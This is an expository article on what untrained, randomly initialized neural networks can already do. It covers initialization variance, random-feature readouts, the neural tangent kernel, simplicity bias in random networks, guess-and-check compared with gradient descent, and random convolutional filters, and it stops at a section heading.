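# Structure and capability in untrained, randomly initialized neural networks

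## What an untrained network is, and what may still be fitted to data

An untrained neural network is a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, still have the random values they received before any learning. Training usually starts right away and replaces these values with fitted ones. Researchers who kept networks in this state, or close to it, found that the networks could already do part of what people usually credit to learning. For example, layers of random filters produce usable image features, and some large random networks contain smaller, accurate networks that a mask can isolate by removing the other weights.

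These findings make trained networks harder to interpret. When a trained network and an untrained network of the same design share a property, such as a good match to brain recordings, it is unclear how much of that property in the trained network comes from training. The answer depends on where the untrained network's structure comes from and on what the experimenters fitted to data, since many "untrained" results involve some fitting.

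### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is a function that passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

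Training needs a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. An algorithm works backward from the output layer to compute the gradient, or how the loss changes with each weight (*Deep Learning for Economists*, 2024). Gradient descent then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats.

A network's architecture consists of its layers, their connections and their activation functions, none of which training changes. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every input value. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, for which a fully connected layer of the same size needs 10¹² weights. Using the same weights at every position (weight sharing) reduces this to about four million. Connecting each unit only to a small window around its position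 (locality) reduces it further, to a few hundred or fewer. The result is a convolutional layer, and its small grid of weights is called a filter, or kernel. A 2×2 filter with weights 0, 1, 2 and 3, placed over pixels with values 0, 1, 3 and 4, gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19. The filter then slides one pixel along and repeats the calculation.

Many convolutional networks also have pooling layers, which summarize small patches. Max pooling over 2×2 patches keeps the highest of each four values. *End-to-end analysis using image classification* (2022) distinguishes the effects of convolution and pooling. Convolution is equivariant to translation, which means that when an object moves in the image, its features move with it but are otherwise unchanged. Max pooling makes the output less sensitive to small shifts. Neither effect depends on the values of the weights, so a network with random filters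 has both.

### Drawing the first weights

If an initialization rule gave all the weights the same value, every unit in a layer would compute the same thing and receive the same gradient, so ordinary gradient descent would never separate them. The layer would behave like a single unit, as *Dive into Deep Learning* points out. Random draws break this symmetry. The usual rules draw each weight independently from a distribution centred on zero, whose spread must still be chosen.

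He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out a suitable spread for ReLU networks. Take a unit with n incoming connections (its fan-in), zero-mean weights w and a bias of zero. The variance of its weighted sum is n · Var(w) · E[x²], where x is an incoming value. But x is itself a ReLU output from the layer below. ReLU wipes out the negative half of a symmetric distribution, so E[x²] is half the variance of the sums in that lower layer. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by ½ · n · Var(w), and the variance stays constant from layer to layer if

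Var(w) = 2/n.

A 3×3 filter that reads 64 feature maps has a fan-in of 576, for instance, and its weights get a standard deviation of 0.059.

The scale of the initial weights matters because errors in it compound. If every layer rescales the signal by a factor β, then L layers rescale it by β^L, which explodes or vanishes in a deep network unless β is close to 1. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that in a network with ten convolutional layers, the fixed standard deviation of 0.01 used in earlier work would make the gradient about 17,000 times smaller than under their rule by the time it passed from the tenth layer to the second. They also tested the older Xavier initialization, whose derivation ignores the activation function and which gives ReLU networks too small a spread. A 22-layer network trained under both rules, but a 30-layer network stalled completely under Xavier and trained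 under the new rule. Where both worked, the final accuracy was about the same (error rates of 33.82 and 33.90 percent in a 14-layer model), so the benefit seems to be that deep networks can train at all.

Initialization practice still varies. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) used a fixed standard deviation of 0.02 to draw most weight matrices in their transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Optimized Weight Initialization on the Stiefel Manifold for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) still treats collapsing variance and "dying" units, which output only zero, as problems that a better initialization rule should address.

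### Architecture, distribution and draw

Whatever an untrained network does comes from its architecture, the distribution its weights are drawn from, or the particular weights drawn. Experiments can partly separate these three sources.

In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) initialized one architecture thousands of times, took a single output number from each copy, and trained a linear classifier on the collected numbers. Because the method pools thousands of random draws, one lucky draw cannot explain the results. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, they used 3,072 such features, as many as an image has pixel values. Features from every neural architecture they tried outperformed the raw pixels, while a random linear projection of the pixels performed only as well as the pixels themselves. Removing the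 skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, made the features of ResNet-18 (a standard image network) worse.

The distribution of the initial weights also mattered, but more for some networks than others. A small convolutional network gave similar features under several initialization rules, while ResNet-18 did best with the rule of He and colleagues and clearly worse with some others.

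Architecture also changes how a network learns, an effect that is easy to mistake for structure present at the start. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, compared a convolutional network with a locally connected one, which has the same windows but separate weights at every position. With P uncorrelated input positions, both networks followed the same learning path, but the convolutional one moved along it exactly P times faster. In natural images, where positions are strongly correlated, the advantage of weight sharing can shrink or, at equal learning rates, reverse. Locality also affected how much data the networks needed. With D features at each position, learning took on the order of D samples with a window of the right size and D log D with a larger one. These results concern inductive bias, the tendency of a learning system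 to prefer some functions over others that fit the same data, and do not directly show what the network computes before its first training step.

In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) transferred part of one architecture's bias to another network without transferring anything learned. They trained a fully connected network to classify images while also training its internal activations, layer by layer, to resemble those of an untrained ResNet with fixed weights. Without this guide, the fully connected network overfitted immediately, fitting the training images but doing badly on new ones. With the guide, it stopped overfitting, although its accuracy remained too low to be useful. Because the guide had learned nothing from data, the improvement must have come from its architecture and initialization.

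Claims that an ability comes from the architecture need testing, just as claims that it comes from training do. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018) found that augmenting the training data with altered copies of the images mattered most for tolerance to shifted images, while the number of pooling layers and the filter size had only a secondary effect. Textbooks attribute this tolerance to convolution and pooling. The two accounts are compatible, because a convolutional layer guarantees only that features move with the object, and later layers can still respond to the features' positions.

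How much the random draw matters seems to depend on the network and the measurement. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared vision networks by which inputs lie close together in their internal representations. Two random draws of one architecture overlapped by 0.83 on average, and random networks from different architecture families by about 0.54. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) found much more variation between draws in tiny networks, which it described by simplicial complexes, structures of points joined into edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives. For one set of inputs and a network with layers of 2, 4, 4 and 4 units, three random seeds gave from 8 to 419 pieces. This is probably partly because randomness averages out less over so few units. A single untrained network is weak evidence, so it is better to treat each initialization as one independent replicate. *Learning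 from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) does this, comparing untrained and trained versions of AlexNet, an early deep image network, across 20 matched initializations.

### How much is fitted to data

Researchers attach the word "untrained" to experiments that fit very different amounts to data. The following scale runs from none to ordinary training.

| Fitted to data | Still random | Typical experiment |
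|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All weights | Measuring a network's responses straight after initialization |
| A linear readout | All layers below the readout | Classifying images from random features |
| A mask | The values of the weights that remain | Searching a random network for an accurate subnetwork |
| Input and output encodings | All layers in between | Getting a random transformer to do arithmetic |
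| All weights, on a single image | Only the starting point | Restoring that one image |
| All weights, on a dataset | Only the starting point | Ordinary training |

Even networks in the top row can contain values fitted to data. Many use batch normalization, layers that recentre and rescale their inputs with a stored mean and variance, which normally come from training data. *PISCES* (2026), which describes a network for detecting anomalies in the solar wind, reports random-weight runs with these statistics at their default values and separate runs with statistics estimated from the training set. Ten of its eleven trained runs scored below the untrained mean. But the untrained system used the same input normalization, scoring formula and thresholding procedure as the trained one, so these, rather than the random weights, could account for a good score. Data also influences the choice of architecture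 because, as Subramaniam and colleagues remark, people building networks select among a few architectures already known to work for a task.

A readout can have many fitted weights. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Amid and colleagues got 3.4 percent accuracy from a linear classifier on raw pixels and 10.3 percent from one on 4,096 features from random networks. The random networks account for the improvement over pixels, but the 10.3 percent also depends on the readout, which has about four million weights fitted to labelled images.

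A lower row does not always mean more fitting, either. A mask changes no weight values, but a network with N weights has 2^N possible masks, and the search among them uses the data. Encodings also vary widely in size. Zhong and Andreas trained only the layers that turn symbols into vectors and back, and froze all the weights in between at their random values. Their balanced-parentheses task had a vocabulary of four symbols, so there were very few numbers to fit. For a memorization task on a small transformer, the encodings made up 262,784 of the network's 659,584 weights, or about 40 percent. The middle layers were random in both networks, but the data could shape the second network's results far more.

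How to interpret each result therefore depends on its place on the scale. If a linear readout succeeds, the random layers already made the relevant information linearly accessible. Success with trained encodings supports the conclusion that the random layers can carry out the computation, given suitable inputs and outputs.

### The linearized network

The scale counts which weights move. It leaves open how far they move, and a network can train all its weights while its internal features hardly change. The standard description of this case is the linearized network. Write θ for all the weights together, θ0 for their initial random values and f(x; θ) for the output on input x. Near the starting point,

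f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0) · (θ − θ0),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The first term is the untrained network's own output. The second is linear in the change of the weights, and its coefficients, the gradients at θ0, stay fixed throughout training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, note that this makes training a random-features method, with the initial gradients as the features. In other words, a linearized network amounts to a readout on fixed random features even though every weight takes part. It does no feature learning, the change in internal representations that many people have in mind when they say that a network has learned something. If only the last layer trains, the formula is exact.

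The neural tangent kernel takes two inputs, x and x′, and returns the inner product of the network's gradients with respect to its parameters at those inputs, ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ). It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output on the other.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced this kernel and proved that, in the limit of infinite width, it becomes a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. In a network of finite width, the kernel also depends on the random draw of those weights and changes during training. The initial output f(x; θ0) remains random even in the infinite-width limit.

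Lee and colleagues proved that, for a small enough learning rate, the gap between a network and its linearization shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. They also found close agreement between the two for a convolutional network with 1,024 channels trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. But they warn that some layers of modern networks may operate far from this linear regime. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the assumption on which the theory depends, "lazy training", which means that the weights barely move from their initial values. When this assumption fails, the untrained network's gradients no longer determine what training can produce.

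### Two possible answers about training

Zhong and Andreas distinguish two explanations for a trained network's ability. The architecture may make the behaviour easy to learn, although the network contains nothing useful before training, or the random network may already implement the behaviour in some form. An untrained control, which is an untrained network measured in the same way as the trained one, helps to tell these explanations apart, though how much it helps depends largely on the choice of control.

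Controls of this kind have given opposite results. In *Reason to Play* (2026), trained Qwen 3.5 language models predicted brain recordings of people playing video games 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as copies with random weights, so architecture alone explains little of the trained models' performance. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with recordings from V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. An untrained network matched the recordings better than a trained one on images 224 pixels wide. However, the trained network had learned from 32-pixel images, and at that size the two scored 0.045 and 0.046, with no detectable difference. Training raised the network's classification accuracy from 10.0 to 75.0 percent but left its match to V1 about the same.

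## Which functions random weights produce

Each setting of a network's weights determines one function from inputs to outputs, so drawing the weights at random also draws a function at random. Some functions are far more likely to be drawn than others because vastly more weight settings compute them. In commonly used networks, the functions with the most settings tend to be simple.

This unevenness exists before any training. Several researchers think it explains much of why trained networks generalize, meaning they give right answers on inputs outside the training data. If they are right, gradient descent mainly has to find some function that fits the training data, and the architecture makes it likely that this function generalizes. Experimenters have tested the idea by replacing gradient descent with guessing weights at random.

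### The infinite-width limit

As the width of a randomly initialized network goes to infinity, its outputs on any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which makes the random function a Gaussian process. This happens because a unit with many incoming connections adds up many independent random terms, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is close to Gaussian. The same holds jointly for the unit's sums on several different inputs. Radford Neal proved the result for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and two groups, led by Jaehoon Lee and Alexander Matthews, extended it to deep networks in 2017 and 2018.

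When the weights are centred on zero, only the kernel remains to be specified. The kernel gives the covariance between the outputs on each pair of inputs. It describes the network before training, unlike the neural tangent kernel, which governs training. The random features of Amid and colleagues estimate a similar kernel for networks of ordinary width, because the product of the outputs on two inputs, averaged over many fresh draws of the weights, approaches their covariance. Since the kernel does not depend on data, predictions based on it have the same limits as predictions based on other fixed features.

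The kernel can be computed layer by layer. Take ReLU layers without bias terms, and two inputs whose weighted sums in some layer have correlation ρ. The average product of the two ReLU outputs, divided by its value for identical inputs, gives the expected cosine between the layer's two output vectors:

ρ′ = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π.

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are unrelated. The weighted sums in the next layer then have correlation ρ′, and the calculation repeats.

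Two unrelated inputs start with a cosine of 0. The term with arccos drops out, which leaves 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer. Applying the formula again gives 0.49 after two layers and 0.60 after three. The cosine changes little for inputs that are already similar, for example from 0.90 to 0.91 after one layer. Exactly opposite inputs, which start with a cosine of −1, have a cosine of 0 after the first layer.

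Random ReLU layers therefore pull different inputs together and keep neighbours close, which makes the resulting function smooth. Suppose that the sign of the output is the network's answer to a yes-or-no question. With three hidden layers, two unrelated inputs get the same answer in about 71 percent of draws, and two inputs that start with a cosine of 0.90 get the same answer in about 88 percent. For a function drawn uniformly from all possible functions, both figures would be 50 percent. With many more layers every cosine approaches 1, and the function becomes nearly constant. (Convolutional networks that output images have a related tendency toward smooth images.)

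### Simple functions come up more often

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured which functions random weights produce in a network small enough for the same function to come up more than once. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), and the network could express almost all of them.

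They drew up to 10¹⁰ sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample could reveal, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies closely followed a Zipf law, in which the function of rank r has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common function would account for slightly more than 1 percent of draws. If the law holds down to the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Gaussian and uniform weights gave nearly the same curve.

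A further sample of 10⁸ draws related frequency to complexity. The measure was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a compression algorithm finds repeating patterns in the list of a function's outputs. All the frequent functions had low complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a general bound for maps from random inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability of drawing the function f, and K(f) approximates its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. Each additional unit of complexity lowers the upper bound on the probability by a factor of 2^a. A simple function can still be rare, because this is only an upper bound. The bound describes the form a bias must take if there is one, but it does not prove that a given network is biased, so the sampling experiment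 was needed. A four-layer convolutional network showed a similar relationship in a test with 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and a different complexity measure.

To connect this bias to generalization, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a theorem from the PAC-Bayes branch of learning theory. Let P(U) be the probability that a random network fits all m training labels. For a method that samples fitting functions in proportion to their initial probability, the expected error ε satisfies

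−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data.

With 1,000 training examples, two classes and δ = 0.05, P(U) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if all functions were equally likely, and the bound on the error would be 51 percent, no better than chance. If the bias raised P(U) to e⁻²⁰⁰, still a tiny probability, the bound would fall to 19 percent. An initial bias toward the right kind of function can let a network generalize from examples that would otherwise not help it predict new cases.

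The argument also requires gradient descent to find the functions that fit the training data in roughly the same proportions as random initialization produces them. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed this. The target function must be simple too. When they trained the small network on more complex targets, its errors on unseen inputs increased.

### Architectures with other biases

Not all neural networks are biased toward simplicity. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated random networks on a regular grid of points, which for two inputs gives a greyscale picture of the function. They measured complexity by the average frequency of the picture's component waves, the average order of its component polynomials, and its compressibility. The three measures agreed closely.

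Fully connected ReLU networks had low complexity at every depth and weight scale tested, with almost no variation between draws. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose dramatically with depth or weight scale. ReLU networks are insensitive to weight scale, at least without bias terms, because doubling a layer's weights only doubles its outputs. A tanh unit flattens out for large inputs, so larger weights turn its gentle slope into a sharp step.

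Other components also changed the bias. Residual connections (the skip connections of ResNet) reduced complexity to near its lowest level for every activation function, because they let the signal bypass the nonlinear steps. Layer normalization, which rescales each layer's values to mean zero and variance one, removed the effect of weight scale. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity, but changing the network's width did not affect it.

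Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies by adding up sine waves with random coefficients. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but it did not generalize, so it was useless in practice. Gradient descent evidently cannot supply a useful bias for every architecture.

A bias toward simple functions can also hurt generalization. In one task, networks had to predict whether the sum of several integers, taken modulo M, fell in the lower part of its range. A smaller M makes the answer alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they fitted the training data perfectly and failed on new data. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the experimenters tuned a multiplier in front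 of the activation, and the faster-alternating versions needed larger multipliers. Tuning did not work for every activation function, so these complexity measures do not capture everything that makes an architecture suit a task.

In another experiment, both a handwritten digit and a band of colour predicted the training label. Networks biased toward low complexity relied on the colour, while networks with intermediate initial complexity learned the digit best.

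The same components had similar effects in GPT-2, an early language model. Teney and colleagues gave copies with random weights one random token (a unit of text) and had each copy generate 100 tokens. Averaged over 1,000 sequences, the output was much more compressible than random text. Replacing the usual activation function with ReLU made the output even simpler, while tanh or sine made it more complex.

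Teney and colleagues think ReLU, residual connections and layer normalization became popular because they suit real data. Some of the simplicity bias in random networks would then come from how people choose architectures.

### Guessing instead of training

If most functions that fit the training data generalize well, then randomly picking a network that fits should work too. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) with a method they call guess-and-check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. They reported test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which works on small random batches of data.

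The networks were versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. Each was used to distinguish two classes of MNIST handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, given between 2 and 32 training images. A LeNet can classify that many images perfectly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, so fitting the training data does not ensure that a network will classify new images correctly. Chiang and colleagues proposed that networks generalize because good solutions occupy much more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, an idea known as the volume hypothesis.

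Chiang and colleagues grouped networks by training loss, after normalizing the weights, and compared guessing with SGD within each group. In slides for a talk on the work, they noted that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most guessed networks have higher losses. Gradient descent keeps lowering the loss after the network has fitted the labels, and the comparison leaves out much of this effect.

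The architecture was essential to the guess-and-check results. Teney and colleagues could reproduce them with a different loss function, but not with their network of random sine waves. Guess-and-check does use data, because the labels determine which random draw of weights is kept.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested the assumption about gradient descent more directly. For a given training set, it estimated how often SGD ends at each function that fits the data and compared this with the function's Bayesian posterior probability, which is its share of the random draws that fit. The two correlated closely, and a tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability in both. The paper concluded that SGD is not the primary source of inductive bias, but allowed for smaller differences between optimizers. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent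 or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) objects that the argument relies on an infinite-width approximation that does not apply to practical networks.

Peleg and Hein also repeated the guess-and-check experiments and found a flaw in the original comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn the starting weights for SGD uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss and its gradients are tiny and SGD practically stops. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network without bias terms leaves its classifications unchanged.

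Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 LeNets per method, all of which perfectly fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8 percent. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while guess-and-check's accuracy did not change. Guess-and-check, which never follows a gradient, thus achieved about 71 percent of the improvement over chance (50 percent) that SGD achieved with standard starting weights, but its networks made more than four times as many errors.

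Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the training data. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, so networks as good as those from SGD must be uncommon among the networks that fit so few images.

They next varied the size of the networks, reasoning that any effect shared equally by both methods comes from the architecture. Increasing the width helped only SGD. Guess-and-check had about the same accuracy at nearly all widths, and its chance of fitting the training images stayed constant, which agrees with Teney and colleagues' finding that width doesn't change complexity. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessed networks improve with width, but they had compared networks of equal normalized loss. Peleg and Hein showed that a different normalization reverses that trend, so average accuracy is the safer measure.

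Adding layers made guess-and-check perform worse in every setting, while SGD's performance stayed flat or fell. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture and suggest that deeper random networks produce more complex functions, since the deeper networks fitted the training images less often. The kernel calculation suggests another possible explanation. As ReLU networks without bias terms, like these, get deeper, their outputs for different inputs become more similar, and a nearly constant function rarely separates two classes. The result may not carry over to larger datasets. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images, and they expect depth to help when data are plentiful.

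### Why small solutions take up so much room

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) proves that guess-and-check generalizes under certain conditions, mainly that some narrow network, the teacher, would label all the data correctly. Suppose a random wide network computes the teacher's function with probability p. Guess-and-check will then probably stop within about 1/p guesses, because the teacher's function fits the data and will probably have been drawn by then. In effect, guess-and-check chooses among about 1/p functions drawn independently of the data. By standard learning theory, roughly log(1/p)/ε examples are enough for the chosen function to have an error below ε.

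The probability p is larger than one might expect because a wide network can copy a narrow one in many ways. In a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, some hidden units can have the teacher's weights while the rest have outgoing weights of zero and incoming weights of any value. For example, if the network has 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units and the teacher has 10 hidden units, only 8,840 of the network's 785,000 weights must take particular values. If each weight has Q possible values, log(1/p) is at most 8,840 · log Q, so the number of examples needed depends mostly on the size of the teacher.

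Buzaglo and colleagues also showed that, among networks that fit the data, the share of bad ones shrinks exponentially as examples are added. But in the example above, with only three possible values per weight, guaranteeing an error below 10 percent would require about 97,000 training examples. The disappointing results of guessing with 16 or 32 images therefore do not contradict the theorem, because it has little bearing on experiments that small.

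For deep networks, this proof needs weights with a limited set of possible values. If weights vary continuously, the exact copies of a small teacher network have zero volume, just as a line has zero area. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved this by counting approximate copies. Some units in the large network approximate the teacher, and their weights can vary within narrow intervals. The remaining units have strongly negative biases, so ReLU sets their outputs to zero and their outgoing weights can take any allowed value. The construction works well only if the teacher is stable, meaning that slight changes to its weights barely change what it computes.

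Suppose a network of width w and depth d explains the data. Madhow and Wang proved that a network drawn uniformly from all large networks of width W and depth D that fit n examples has an error of at most wdWD/n, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The large network has about W²D weights, so the bound grows more slowly with width than the number of weights does.

Madhow and Wang also allowed an adversary to corrupt some of the labels. The sampled network must fit the wrong labels too, but it can still label most new inputs correctly if few labels are wrong. If a constant fraction are wrong, the guaranteed error no longer falls to zero, and the guarantee becomes useless for very large datasets. They acknowledge that uniform sampling is impractical as a learning method, but they study it because any generalization it achieves must come from the architecture, not the optimizer.

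### More training data

Experiments on larger datasets have given the volume hypothesis more support. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who used simulation methods from molecular dynamics to estimate how weight settings are distributed. In many of their models, most settings with low training loss generalized about as well as SGD solutions, or better. In one example, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

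Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement with Peleg and Hein, so they studied intermediate amounts. They used small convolutional networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and trained them to recognize ten classes of digits or clothing from 30, 300 or 600 images. The networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, too many for guessing to be feasible.

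They instead used a method from statistical physics called the Wang–Landau algorithm. It changes a few weights at a time and is less likely to accept a change the more often it has already visited the resulting combination of training and test accuracy. The corrections needed to even out the visits give the number of weight settings that produce each combination. Among settings with perfect training accuracy, one test accuracy was the most common and the number of settings fell steeply on either side of it, so randomly sampling these settings would almost always give that accuracy.

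Across three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of gradient-based learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This supports the idea that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce. But 600 images is still a small training set, and weights limited to two values may behave differently from ordinary ones.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, offer a possible reason why data would have this effect. They measured the volumes around solutions that networks had reached with different amounts of training data. Some solutions generalized well but were sharp, meaning that small changes to the weights quickly raised the loss. On a small training set, these solutions occupied so little volume that training was unlikely to find them. With more data, their volume became large relative to that of the alternatives, presumably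 because the extra examples ruled out many of the bad solutions that had occupied more volume.

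## Random convolutional filters with a trained classifier

Fitting a linear readout to one frozen random network uses labels much more efficiently than guess-and-check. Researchers have mostly tried this with convolutional networks on photographs, and the results sometimes come close to those of full training.

Kevin Jarrett and colleagues drew attention to the method in 2009 with *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* One layer of random filters, followed by pooling and a linear classifier, correctly classified 53 percent of test images from Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects in 101 categories. Learning the filters, first from unlabelled images and then from labels, raised this only to 54.2 percent. With two layers of filters, the random network reached almost 63 percent and the trained one more than 65 percent. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised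 Feature Learning* (2011), Saxe, Koh and colleagues called the one-layer result anomalous and set out to explain it.

### Filtering, rectification, normalization and pooling

Each stage of these networks applies four operations, and only the filters contain weights that training could change. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up written in 2011, describes a two-stage version. The first stage applies 64 filters of 9 by 9 pixels to a greyscale image of 143 by 143 pixels, producing 64 maps of filter responses.

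Rectification then replaces each response with its absolute value, so the average over a patch measures how strongly a pattern is present there, regardless of its exact position. Without rectification, pooling would be of little use, because weights drawn from a distribution centred on zero give both positive and negative responses, which tend to cancel in the average even where the filter responds strongly. The stage would also be linear, so the classifier could do no more than one trained on raw pixels.

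Normalization subtracts from each value a weighted average of its neighbours, across all the maps, and divides the result by the neighbours' standard deviation (or by a constant, if the constant is larger). This evens out differences in contrast between parts of an image. Jarrett and colleagues recorded the feature maps of photographs and searched for inputs that would reproduce them. With normalization, these inputs looked much more like the original photographs, which suggests that the maps had kept more information. Accuracy on Caltech-101 was 64.1 percent with normalization and 59 percent without it. Both networks in this comparison had trained filters, so the result is only indirect evidence about random filters.

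Pooling averages the values in 10-by-10 windows and shrinks each map to 26 by 26, which reduces the number of weights the classifier has to fit. The second stage repeats all four operations and leaves 4,096 numbers for the classifier.

Caltech-101 also favoured random filters because its training set was small. It had 30 images per category, or about 3,000 in all, while the filters of the second stage alone have more than 330,000 weights. When Jarrett and colleagues trained all the weights of one such network from a random start, using only the labels, it reached 63.3 percent, about the same as two random stages in 2009. CIFAR-10 has thousands of images per class, and a two-stage network scored 47.5 percent on it with random filters and 70.5 percent after training. The networks differ in detail from those used on Caltech-101, but the gap between random and trained filters was 23 percentage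 points on CIFAR-10, compared with a few points on Caltech-101.

### Why random filters respond to stripes

Saxe and colleagues looked for an explanation in a network simple enough to analyse. Its basic element is a square-pooling unit, which views a patch x of n by n pixels through one filter f of k by k weights. The unit slides the filter over the patch, squares every response and adds up the squares:

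p(x) = Σ (f ∗ x)²ᵢⱼ,

where f ∗ x is the grid of filter responses. Squaring does the job that the absolute value does in the networks of Jarrett and colleagues. Saxe and colleagues asked which patch produces the largest p(x), among all patches whose squared pixel values add up to 1.

One might expect a random filter to respond best to a random-looking patch. They proved that the best patch is instead a regular pattern of light and dark stripes:

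x[m, s] = (√2/n) · cos(2πvm/n + 2πhs/n + φ).

Here m and s are the row and column of a pixel. The vertical and horizontal frequencies, v and h, are those at which the filter is strongest, and together they set the width and direction of the stripes. The phase φ sets where the stripes begin and can take any value. The theorem assumes circular convolution, in which the filter wraps around the edges of the patch. It also assumes that the filter's strongest component is not the constant one. If it were, the best patch would be uniform.

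The proof uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a patch as a sum of waves without changing its total energy (the sum of its squared values). Circular convolution multiplies the amplitude of each wave by the filter's amplitude at that frequency and doesn't mix the waves. With hats marking the transformed filter and patch, the response becomes

p(x) = Σ |f̂(ω)|² · |x̂(ω)|²,

with one term for each frequency ω. Since the values of |x̂(ω)|² add up to 1, p(x) is a weighted average of the values of |f̂(ω)|². It is therefore largest when the patch puts all its energy at the filter's strongest frequency. A random filter contains many frequencies, but squaring exaggerates the differences between them, so amplitudes of 3 and 2 count as 9 and 4. The phase of the patch does not appear in the formula, which is why φ is free.

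A one-dimensional example shows both effects. On a ring of four pixels, each response of the filter (1, 0, −1) is the difference between two opposite pixels. For the patch (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2, which is a wave with a period of four pixels, the squared responses sum to 4. The sum is also 4 when the wave is shifted by half a pixel, to (1, 1, −1, −1)/2. It is 2 for a single bright pixel, and 0 for a patch that is uniform or alternates between light and dark.

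A square-pooling unit is frequency selective, meaning it responds most strongly to stripes of one width and direction, and translation invariant, meaning its response does not change when the stripes move. Both properties hold for any filter, including a random one. Trained networks usually develop first-layer filters that detect oriented stripes (Gabor filters), and designers of recognition systems have long built such filters by hand. Convolution and pooling give a square-pooling network with random filters a similar sensitivity.

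Real networks use ordinary convolution, which does not wrap filters around the edges. For this case, Saxe and colleagues proved that some striped patch comes within 4k³‖f‖²/n of the largest possible response, where k is the filter's width, n is the patch's width and ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared filter weights. The margin shrinks toward zero as the patch grows. No patch can produce a response above k²‖f‖², so the guarantee is informative only when n is greater than 4k, which for a 6 by 6 filter means a patch more than 24 pixels wide. Saxe and colleagues illustrated the result with 20 by 20 pixel patches, where the best inputs still differed from regular stripes mainly near the edges.

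### Testing the explanation

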